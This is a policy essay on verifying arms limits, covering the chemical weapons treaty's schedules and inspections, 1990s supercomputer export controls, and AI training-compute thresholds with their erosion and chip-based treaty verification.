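Each country may make a total of no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals a year, normally at one small approved facility. One other site may make up to 10 kg a year for protective work, such as testing gas masks. Laboratories may make less than 100 grams a year for medicine or research without declaring it, which spares university chemists the paperwork. These thresholds suit a treaty about armies, which need tonnes of a chemical weapon, but an assassin needs far less than 100 grams of a nerve agent.

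Inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice before visiting a Schedule 2 site and stay for up to 96 hours. No site receives more than two of these inspections a year. The inspectors check that the plant has made what its owner declared, that nobody has diverted the declared chemicals, and that the site has no Schedule 1 chemicals. They concentrate on the declared plants and have to ask to see the rest of the site, where the host can apply managed access.

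The rules also limit what other governments learn. Any member state can ask the OPCW for a list of declared Schedule 2 sites, with their owners, addresses, main activities and the names of the chemicals. The list leaves out production capacity and tonnages, which would interest a competitor more. Inspectors see those figures, but they work for the OPCW.

Sampling is narrow for a similar reason. Under the annex, inspectors take samples at Schedule 2 sites to check for undeclared *scheduled* chemicals. They can run the analysis in a "blinded" mode, in which software compares the sample with a library of relevant chemicals and reports only the matches. This keeps a company's secret intermediate product confidential because it is not in the library, but the analysis would also miss a new nerve agent that had not been added.

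The list matters even at plants that make unlisted chemicals, which received 65% of the 2025 inspections. The inspectors' particular task there is to make sure that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals, so the fourth category expands the range of plants they visit much more than the range of chemicals they look for.

It also means that inspectors can visit each plant only rarely. States have declared roughly 4,000 plants of this kind that are large enough to inspect. At 130 visits a year, the average plant would be inspected about once every 30 years. The agency chooses sites partly by risk, so higher-risk plants should be inspected sooner. It completed all 200 industry inspections planned for 2025, in 39 countries, and planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. Arias warned that travel costs, insecurity and restrictions in some countries might prevent it from completing the 2026 plan.

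Still, this is a much better position than the biological weapons negotiators were in. Producing chemical weapons on a military scale requires recognisable facilities, which the United States thought biological weapons production did not need.

### Adding the Novichoks

On March 4, 2018, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter collapsed in the English city of Salisbury. Someone had put a nerve agent on Skripal's front door. Both survived, but in nearby Amesbury a woman named Dawn Sturgess came into contact with the same kind of agent from a discarded perfume bottle, and she died that July. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it.

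The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed during the Cold War. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the programme, had revealed its existence in the early 1990s, but no Novichok was on the schedules. The agents had been illegal as weapons since 1997, so The Wire was wrong to report in 2019 that a "ban on Novichok" would take effect within 180 days. States that wanted to list them were trying to bring them under the rules on declarations and inspections.

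The treaty has two procedures for changes, both described in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article XV Amendments*. An amendment to the main text needs a special conference, a majority of all member states and no vote against. Every state that voted for it must then ratify it. This makes the definition of a chemical weapon extremely hard to change. Technical changes to the annexes can go through a quicker procedure, and all changes to the schedules must use it. The Novichok case went through every stage:

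1. A state sends its proposal to the director-general, who passes it to all the others. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed two families of Novichoks on October 16, 2018. Russia sent in its own proposal at the end of November.
2. The director-general has 60 days to assess the consequences. He finished with the joint proposal on December 14, one day early, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021).
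3. The Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, has 90 days to make a recommendation. It recommended the joint proposal on January 14, 2019, the last day allowed. It did not back Russia's proposal in its original form.
4. If no state objects within another 90 days, the change is approved. Russia objected to the joint proposal.
5. After an objection, the decision goes to the next annual conference of all the members, which can approve a change by a two-thirds majority if it can't reach consensus. On November 27, 2019, the conference adopted both the joint proposal and a revised Russian one by consensus.
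6. The change binds every member 180 days after the director-general announces it. OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) gives the date as June 7, 2020.

The process took 600 days. Without the objection, the deadlines would have limited it to about 360. Even 600 days is quick for a treaty with 193 members, especially since the state that Britain accused of the attack had to agree. But governments had known about the Novichoks for about 25 years before anyone submitted a proposal, so most of the delay came before the procedure began.

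No state can opt out of a change to the schedules, although national law may take longer to reflect it. According to Canada's official text, the changes took effect for Canada on February 5, 2021, eight months after they took effect under the treaty.

Russia's proposal covered another Novichok and a group of nerve agents called carbamates, which had also interested American military chemists. This may have made agreement easier, because both sides could describe the result as a general update instead of a judgment on the Salisbury poisoning. Chemistry World counted five new families of chemicals in all. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* describes months of wrangling before the decision.

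The new entries probably won't lead any state to declare a secret arsenal, because a state that was hiding Novichoks in 2019 was already violating the treaty. But after June 2020, inspectors who found a Novichok at a chemical plant without approval to make it no longer had to work out what it was for, because its presence was a violation. Defence laboratories that make small amounts of Novichoks to test antidotes or detectors also have to account for what they make.

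### What states leave off

The new entries do not cover everything governments have worried about. Russia dropped one group of chemicals from its original proposal during the negotiations. The conference also added the finished agents but not the precursors specific to them. The Australia Group, an informal export-control club, put some of those precursors on its own list in 2020, but its controls bind only its participants and do not involve inspections.

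One reason to leave a chemical off the schedules is that they are public. A state that proposes an entry has to name the chemical or describe its structure, which tells readers that experts consider it a practical weapon. Governments were cautious about the Novichoks for years. After Mirzayanov published structures in a 2008 memoir, the US State Department told its diplomats to avoid discussing the book, according to a leaked 2009 cable. After the Salisbury attack, the OPCW gave member governments the poison's name and structure in a confidential report but left them out of the public summary.

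This caution made sense while the information was secret, because a terrorist group might have learned something from the list. It made less sense after 2008, when anyone could buy the book. By then, leaving the chemicals off the list mainly meant that inspectors had no official entry to look for. Listing a whole family of chemicals partly solves the problem, because it covers many variants without showing which would make the best weapons. A slightly altered molecule is also less likely to fall outside the list.

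Even so, people can disagree about what an entry covers. Chemists identify substances by registry numbers, and two versions of the same molecule can have different numbers, for instance if one contains a heavier form of an atom. Britain therefore licenses chemicals by structure. Its rules cover such variants of many Schedule 1 entries, along with some of their salts and mirror-image forms, even when the treaty does not name them. The British guidance makes exceptions for some products that contain tiny amounts of licensable chemicals, such as shellfish-poisoning test kits and some cancer treatments, and these exceptions also need to be kept up to date.

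### Chlorine in Syria

Chlorine is not in any of the schedules. Water companies use it as a disinfectant, and industry uses too much of it for anyone to account for every cylinder. It is not an organic chemical, so making it does not bring a plant into the fourth category of declarations.

Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and gave up a declared stockpile of more traditional agents. Its armed forces then repeatedly dropped chlorine on rebel-held towns. In 2023, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people whom they could name. In a report published in January 2026, they concluded that a helicopter under the control of a Syrian air force unit had dropped at least one yellow pressurised cylinder at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people.

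These cases were legally easy because chlorine becomes a chemical weapon when someone uses it to poison people. Investigators could call it one without a state first proposing to add it to the treaty's lists. But the inspection system gave no warning, and the Kafr Zeita report came more than nine years after the attack.

Adding chlorine to Schedule 3 would not have helped much. Declarations under that schedule begin at 30 tonnes a year, and a single cylinder holds far less. A threshold low enough to cover one cylinder would also cover waterworks all over the world. The decision to list an item should depend on whether inspectors have a realistic way to tell illegal holdings from legal ones, as well as on its usefulness as a weapon.

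Syria deceived the inspectors about listed chemicals too. The inspectors have identified 26 problems with its declarations since 2014, and only seven had been resolved by March 2026. Some of the unresolved problems involve large quantities of agents and munitions. More than 100 locations may have been involved in the programme. The agency had suspected for years that the declarations were incomplete, but it got much better access only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. Between March 2025 and March 2026, its teams visited 20 locations, and the new authorities handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents.

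Even a cooperative host can lose evidence. In August 2025, experts from the old programme told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The agency asked the Syrian authorities to leave them in place and postponed its visit for safety reasons. When the team arrived on January 27, 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said they had been removed in December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard, where the inspectors found parts that may have come from them. There has been progress since, and in August 2026 the agency verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs, according to a speech by its new head, Sabrina Dallafior, reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

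The OPCW also needs permission to look into other alleged attacks, and the treaty's ban on every poison does not help much if nobody asks for an investigation. In 2018 its members told it to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria, but they have not given it a standing mandate to do so elsewhere. There are now serious allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war. Arias said in March that he had received no sufficiently substantiated request for further work there, and that his staff had no authority to act on their own initiative.

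### Poisons and purposes nobody had settled

In February 2026, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine. They based this on samples from his body. Russia denies killing him. Epibatidine is a toxin from a South American frog, and chemists can also make it in a laboratory. It is not in the treaty's schedules, although according to the OPCW it is more toxic than VX, a Schedule 1 nerve agent.

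Arias replied to the five governments on March 2 that using any toxic chemical, whatever its origin, to kill or harm people through its toxicity falls under Article II. The Biological Weapons Convention also covers toxins, so it can apply too. The law likewise covered the Novichok attack before anyone had listed the agent. But routine inspections were not designed to find a few doses of an unlisted toxin, and adding the toxin to the list would hardly make them better at finding such small amounts.

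Some disputes are about the purpose rather than the chemical itself. In October 2002, Chechen militants took hundreds of people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped in an aerosol of drugs related to fentanyl, a powerful painkiller, before storming the building. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the drugs. Russia could describe this as law enforcement, which the treaty permits.

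Such drugs act on the central nervous system and, unlike tear gas, can stop a person's breathing if the dose is slightly too high. Nobody can control the dose that each person in a crowded room inhales. Critics also feared that the exception would give states a lawful reason to develop these drugs in forms suitable for weapons, along with equipment to spread them, both of which soldiers could use as easily as police.

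In December 2021, the OPCW's members voted 85 to 10, with many abstentions, that spraying such drugs as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. Russia and China were among those opposed. The decision clarified how the treaty's existing wording applies to aerosol use and added nothing to the schedules. Listing the drugs would have been awkward because hospitals need them.

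A ban based on purpose still needs some maintenance. The basic rule covers new poisons without an update, but its exceptions can become disputed when someone finds a new use for a poison. The decision on this dispute came 19 years after the Moscow siege, compared with 600 days for the Novichoks, and the states that voted against it may not accept its interpretation.

### The inspection nobody has requested

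Article IX of the treaty lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, including at undeclared sites. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. Supporters of strong investigations wanted this "red light" rule in the biological protocol. Managed access applies, and the host can keep the inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country.

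That delay is less serious for chemicals than it might seem, because their traces can be hard to remove. In August 2025, a sample from an undeclared site in Syria tested positive for a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown products, months after the fall of the government that had run the programme.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, although members have accused one another of violations many times. A government that requests one has to name a particular site, which may reveal how its spies learned of it. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim innocence. It can also demand an inspection in return. After the Salisbury poisoning, Britain invited OPCW experts to take their own samples in England. The experts could confirm what the poison was, but an inspection of a Russian laboratory might have shown who had made it.

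The threat of a challenge inspection may deter cheating without anyone using it. We can't tell from the record, because there would be no inspections whether the threat worked or states were too afraid of the political consequences to request one. But a threat that no one has carried out since the treaty took effect in 1997 must have become less frightening. States would also find it hard to repair the system. Article XV excludes the main rules for challenge inspections from the quick procedure, so a single vote against an amendment could block it.

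Without challenge inspections, the OPCW depends heavily on declarations. Its inspectors can visit thousands of plants that their owners have reported, but they have no routine way to enter an unreported building.

### Molecules from software

In 2022, Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins reported an experiment with drug-discovery software from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company where Urbina and Ekins worked. The software normally proposed useful molecules and penalised those likely to be toxic. The researchers made it reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic. They included VX and other known chemical warfare agents, as well as new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic than the known agents.

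The team made none of them, so nobody knows how many could be made or would be as poisonous as the program predicted. To turn one into a weapon, someone would also have to produce it, keep it stable and deliver it. But the experiment used an ordinary commercial tool that is primitive by 2026 standards.

The treaty already bans all 40,000 molecules if anyone makes them as weapons. The schedules could never list them individually. Entries for chemical families would cover some, perhaps many, but a program can also search for molecules outside those families. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the work of a 15-member expert group that met during 2025, notes that thousands of possible relatives of known agents may be similarly lethal but "fall outside current control parameters". It also warns that software could find ways to make known agents from unscheduled precursors, revealing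 "blind spots" in the inspection system.

The second problem may be more serious for inspectors. A new agent still has to be tested, and a state that wants a reliable weapon may prefer an agent that armies have already studied. If it can make a known agent from ingredients no one has to declare, it avoids the part of the system meant to give early warning.

The OPCW was slow to act on AI, although its Scientific Advisory Board has followed related developments since 2012 and held a workshop on AI in chemistry in June 2022. The agency convened ten outside experts in April 2024 and held a conference with Morocco for 190 people that October, then set up the working group. The group's report, dated March 2026, has 16 recommendations, including keeping a list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, especially those that do not check who their customers are, and developing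 a list of warning signs of misuse. The group also wants the OPCW to hire AI specialists, which suggests that it has few.

Some of the recommendations would help the inspectors directly. The OPCW receives declarations in several languages and formats, and the group proposes an AI system that would translate them and turn them into searchable data for human experts to check. Other software could look for inconsistencies, such as a shipment that the exporting country reports but the receiving country does not. These tools could help target inspections better. They would help much less with undeclared sites, unless satellite images or other public information revealed them.

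The group also looked at "cloud labs", which are laboratories that customers control over the internet. Robots carry out the experiments, and the customer may never touch a chemical. RAND, an American think tank, identified 15 organisations that run such labs. Anyone watching purchases of chemicals and equipment would see only a laboratory buying its normal supplies, so the evidence of a forbidden purpose might be in the customer's instructions. The group suggested checks on customers and records of what they order. For now these would mostly be voluntary, and the OPCW has no mandate to regulate AI.

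The most ambitious proposal is to use AI to map chemicals similar to known agents, and new ways of making them, before a weapons programme does. Inspectors could then add the most worrying chemicals to the library they compare samples with, which might help them well before the treaty's lists could be amended under Article XV. But the map would also be a guide to undeclared weapons for anyone who stole it. The OPCW blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails in the few months before March 2026, and Arias described some of the attacks on its systems as sophisticated and highly tailored.

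## Limits set in computing power, from 1990s export controls to AI training

Governments restricted sales of fast computers long before anyone proposed limiting computing power for AI. The United States and its Cold War allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc, and in 1984 the United States and Japan, then the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their supercomputer sales to countries outside the bloc as well. They worried that buyers would use the machines to design nuclear weapons or simulate tests of them. Officials could not reliably know what a foreign laboratory would run on a computer, but they could look up its speed, so they based the limits on speed.

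### A limit that rose a thousandfold

American companies needed a licence to export a computer whose performance exceeded a limit set in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, traces that limit from 195 MTOPS in 1992 to 190,000 in 2002. From 1996 the limit depended on the destination. The table shows the limit for "tier 3" countries, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. It draws on the same report and on *Export Controls* (2000) and *Export Controls* (2002), two audits by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which examines government programmes for Congress.

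| Year of change | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Before the tiers |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Before the tiers |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 for military buyers |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 for military buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | One limit for all buyers from here on |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | |

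The limit doubled every year on average. It had to rise because ordinary computers were catching up with it. By 2004 most new desktop machines ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1992 rule a company would have needed a licence to ship an office computer abroad.

A computer remains just as useful for designing weapons when it becomes common. American engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a 958-MTOPS machine. In 2001 the agency that runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories concluded that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help Chinese weapons designers. Computers at or below the 2002 limit of 190,000 MTOPS could do 98% of the US Defense Department's military computing. Defense officials told GAO that they had chosen that limit because of the market and what they believed they could control, so it reflected what was on sale and was a poor guide to which computers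 were dangerous.

The estimate was also poor. The government justified the 2002 increase with the computer industry's prediction that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips would be widely available early that year. GAO contacted the ten companies that the government had named as makers of these servers and found that, as of May 2002, only Unisys was making one.

### Clusters of ordinary machines

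The licensing rules applied to each computer separately, so a buyer could get around them with a cluster. In a cluster, computers linked by a network each work on part of a calculation and exchange results as they go. Ten machines of 7,000 MTOPS have a theoretical total of 70,000 MTOPS. In late 2000 an American company could have sold all ten to a buyer in China without a licence, because each was well below the limit of 28,000 MTOPS.

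According to GAO, people had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, and a research centre in India, a tier 3 country, had its own cluster. Analysts at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory warned that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security".

A cluster was still worse than a supercomputer with the same theoretical speed. Its computers spent time waiting for one another's results, and staff at the Los Alamos laboratory said that running a cluster was harder than building one. Without a manufacturer's software, the operators had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand. In October 2001 a Defense Department analysis concluded that clusters did not provide the capabilities of a stand-alone machine. The State Department nevertheless thought that clusters had made the controls unworkable.

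In 2000 GAO called the controls ineffective because of clusters, and in 2002 it objected to raising the limit because some countries had trouble building them. The two positions are compatible. The controls could still delay and hinder a weapons programme, which is a reasonable aim for an export rule, even though they could no longer cap the computing power of a country willing to make the effort to build clusters.

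Replacing MTOPS as the measure took much longer than changing the limit. In 1995, a study for the Commerce and Defense departments concluded that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls, and by 2001 GAO and two expert panels wanted to abandon it. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he supported ending the controls. But Congress had written MTOPS into a defence law in 1997, so the president could raise the limit but not drop the measure. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of countries that now coordinates such controls, did not approve a new measure until December 2005.

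### Visits to exported computers

The 1997 law also required American officials to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS that companies exported to a tier 3 country. By 1999 they had made 104 of the 390 required visits and found two possible diversions, according to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*. Most of the unvisited machines were in China, which had allowed no such visits before an agreement in June 1998. By January 2002 the backlog had grown to about 700. A Commerce Department official testified that China's government decided when visits took place, but also that some of the remaining visits were to computers too slow to need controlling any more.

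A completed visit could show that a computer was still in the right building, but GAO noted that the visits, as officials traditionally carried them out, did not verify what it was used for. Officials could not tell by looking at a computer whether its users were designing a warhead or forecasting the weather.

When the United States learned of a diversion, it was sometimes able to reverse it. In 1997 a distributor in Hong Kong allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military research institute in Changsha without a licence. The computer was returned to the United States that November. Russia reportedly evaded the licensing rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for its nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov. After two years of negotiations, it agreed to move them to a new commercial computing centre in the same town.

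Officials still struggle with these visits. A 2026 audit by the Commerce Department's inspector general found that the department was not effectively monitoring some of its checks on exports to China and Hong Kong (Salehi, 2026).

### How to count a training run

AI rules instead set a training-compute threshold, which is a total number of operations, and apply to any model whose training took more. Clustering machines does not help a developer stay below the threshold, because the operations on all of them count toward the total. Using slower machines only makes the training take longer.

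There are two common ways to estimate the total. One starts from the model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

A model's parameters are its weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the training took 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

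The other method starts from the hardware:

operations = chips × seconds × top speed of a chip × share of that speed achieved.

A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, does about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days. A developer would need about 29,000 of these chips to reach 10^26 operations in that time, or about 8,000 to reach it in a year. An inspector who had both the model's design and the records of the chips could estimate the total from each and compare the results.

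Post-training makes training compute harder to count. In reinforcement learning, a model may write many attempts at a task for each one that changes its weights, and someone has to decide whether writing the failed attempts counts as training. California's rule includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the model, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also count the compute a developer spends generating artificial training data. They accept estimates within 30% of the true figure, an error that hardly matters if the threshold is only a rough guide to danger.

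### Thresholds in law

Regulators wanted a measure they could apply before there was a model to test, and developers have to plan their compute before training begins. Models trained with more compute had also tended to be more capable, and a high threshold would spare universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler made this case in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), and added that outsiders can verify compute more easily than most alternatives.

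| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Main consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The developer must notify the European Commission, and assess and reduce serious risks | In force |
| US executive order of October 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer had to report to the government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
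| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The developer must publish safety information; stricter duties apply above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with similar ones passed in New York and Illinois. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, provided the compute had cost more than $100 million. The law now applies to large developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

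The 2023 order set a lower threshold for biology because the same amount of compute can carry different risks in different models. A model trained mainly on genetic sequences may be dangerous in a narrow way after a thousandth of the training compute that a general model receives.

The thresholds were also bound to cover more models each year as chips improved and companies bought more of them. Kumar and Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that between 103 and 306 models would have crossed 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would have crossed 10^26, with each year adding more than the last. A regulator that wanted to watch only the few leading models would therefore have to raise the threshold, as American officials did in the 1990s.

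### How fast a threshold erodes

Algorithms push the other way. As developers find better methods, they can reach the same capability with less compute, and a model as dangerous as the ones the threshold was meant to catch can end up below it. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that once took *C* operations will take

C ÷ g^t

after *t* years. The table starts from a capability that takes 10^26 operations today.

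| Yearly improvement (g) | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 16 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 months |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

At a sixfold improvement, the job that needed 29,000 chips for 100 days would need about 800 two years later.

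All four values of *g* come from published estimates. The lowest is from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compared how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. It found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year, with plausible halving times from 5 to 14 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) put the results of many different tests on one scale and got about 6. Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gave estimates from 16 to 60.

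The estimates differ largely because they measure different things. The estimate of 3 is based on how well models predict text, so it leaves out most improvements in post-training. Tests of what models can do, such as answering science questions or writing code, include those improvements. Scher asked how much less compute later models used to match a score that a leading model had already reached. Unlike the leader, developers who are catching up know the result is possible, can often read how others got it, and can train on text that a stronger model wrote. Some also tune their models to the tests, which makes the improvement look larger than it is.

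The formula also assumes that *g* is the same for everyone, which is probably false. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a method that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 operations but 4-fold in a run of 10^25. Gundlach and colleagues found real cases in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Earlier work had estimated that efficiency improved 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach's team tested individual inventions in small models and added estimates for the rest, but could account for less than a 100-fold improvement. Most of the remaining gain they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with the size of the run.

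This makes small groups somewhat less worrying, because the gains at the largest companies may not carry over to a cheap computer. The bottom row of the table implies that after two years about eight chips would do the work of 29,000, which I would not expect.

For a treaty, though, the catching-up rate is probably closer to the right one than the estimate of 3. A state that cheats on a limit only has to match a capability that others have already shown to be possible, and it can use whatever methods have been published or stolen by then.

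### Claude models below the threshold

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gave the clearest evidence so far that the computing thresholds in AI laws are becoming less effective. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 training operations. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

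*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes post-training. The post also quotes Anthropic as saying that many of the models used "considerably less". Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covers most models, so the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

A model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a "frontier model" under SB 53, so California's duties for each new frontier model would not apply to it. But according to the California Department of Technology, a company counts as a frontier developer once it has trained, or started to train, a single model above the threshold. If Anthropic's largest models are above it, the company has to publish a safety framework, though it may not have to report on each of its other models.

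Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high. Four days earlier David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, had put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). That may be right for the very largest models, but it is at least ten times too high for most of Anthropic's. Forecasts like Kumar and Manning's depend on such estimates, so fewer models may have crossed the thresholds than those forecasts predicted. If analysts can be this far off about a well-known company, a government could not rely on such estimates to judge whether a rival was keeping to a treaty, and would need access to the records or the chips.

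backslashN draws a gloomier conclusion, that this is "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. If a leading model needs much less compute than people thought, the clusters too small for anyone to monitor become dangerous sooner.

That is a serious problem, but the final training run uses only part of the computing power needed to develop a leading model. Developers also run many experiments to find the methods that make the run efficient, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Monitors could therefore expect to notice a country trying to develop a leading model by itself, but they would have much more trouble detecting one that had obtained the methods and needed only the final run. The value of a compute limit therefore depends partly on how well companies keep their algorithms secret,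 and inspecting a foreign company cannot show whether its secrets have already leaked.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. Tests of each model would then determine what its developer has to do. Defenders of thresholds have not claimed that compute measures danger precisely, and a filter can wrongly pick out some harmless models without doing much damage, since their developers only have to submit a notification and run some tests.

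Missing a dangerous model is worse. Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds would miss such models because the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. The Claude disclosure supports her argument, since a filter at 10^26 now lets through the frontier-advancing models it was supposed to catch.

The European law partly remedies this, because crossing 10^25 creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk, which its developer can try to rebut. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or reach are comparable. The chemical weapons treaty similarly combines schedules with a general purpose criterion. But the Commission can only designate a model it has heard of, and an army, unlike a company that sells its model to the public, could keep one hidden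 for a long time.

California's revenue test has the same weakness. It sensibly spares small companies and answers much of Sacks's complaint that a federal threshold of 10^25 could burden them and favour richer laboratories. Ball and Ramakrishnan went further in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) and proposed regulating companies by features such as their spending on AI research, so that a law would not depend on the compute used to train any one model. These tests work for businesses that file accounts, but a secret government programme has no revenue, and outsiders would have to rely on the government's own account of its budget.

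### Changing the number

Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but at a sixfold yearly improvement, California would have to divide it by six every year to keep covering the same capability. A threshold of 10^25 would probably cover most of the Claude models that 10^26 misses, though Kaplan's figures aren't enough to confirm this. It would also cover many models that are no longer near the frontier, and their number would keep growing.

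Lawmakers could avoid the yearly vote by writing the erosion formula into the law, but they would first have to agree on *g*. After two years, a threshold that falls threefold a year is 400 times as high as one that falls sixtyfold a year. The companies have the best data, but they also have a financial interest in what value is chosen. Davidson has called on them to publish more of it, though to help forecast how fast AI could improve itself rather than to set the threshold.

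Regulators could instead tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning found that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run would catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which is a manageable number for a regulator. But the threshold would rise as the largest run grew, while the compute needed for any given dangerous capability fell. The 1990s limit on computers had the same fault, because officials moved it with the market and lost track of what they were trying to prevent.

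The third choice is to delegate the change to an agency. The European Commission can amend its threshold to reflect better algorithms or hardware, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. California's Department of Technology only makes recommendations to the legislature. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* directs the department to consider, among other things, whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether anyone besides the developer can verify it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes which companies the law should cover as one of the main choices still facing the state.

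Delegation seems the best of these options, provided the agency can change the unit as well as the number. The American president could change the number in the 1990s and did so seven times in about eight years, always to loosen the controls. Companies had lobbied for higher limits, and nobody with comparable influence gained from lower ones. An AI threshold needs to move down to keep covering the same danger, so the agency would have to act against the industry's wishes nearly every time. Congress required the president to explain how each change would affect national security, but the changes went ahead even though GAO repeatedly found the explanations inadequate.

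Delegation would be harder in a treaty. In January 2002 the United States raised its computer limit to 190,000 MTOPS without the agreement of its Wassenaar partners, who kept theirs at 28,000 until they adopted the higher figure that December. In an arms control treaty, the other parties might treat this as a violation. But a limit could become outdated while the parties wait for agreement. Adding the Novichoks to the chemical weapons schedules took 600 days. If parties to an AI treaty took as long to lower a compute threshold, and algorithms improved sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about nineteenfold while they negotiated.

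Each reduction would also make the limit harder to verify. Inspectors have a fair chance of finding 29,000 chips running for 100 days, because that many chips need a large building and a lot of electricity. But 800 chips would fit in an ordinary data centre among other customers' machines.

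## Proposals to verify an AI treaty through chips and data centres

Most proposals for verifying an AI treaty rely on hardware. Inspectors cannot keep track of weights that anyone can copy, and they cannot judge a company's algorithms without seeing its secrets. Chips are easier to track because a few firms make them, inspectors can count them, and large numbers of them need special buildings and a lot of electricity.

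Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe an AI chip supply chain that depends on a few companies. Nvidia, an American company, designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory the chips need. China is developing its own supply chain, but Scher and colleagues think a secret one would be hard to build.

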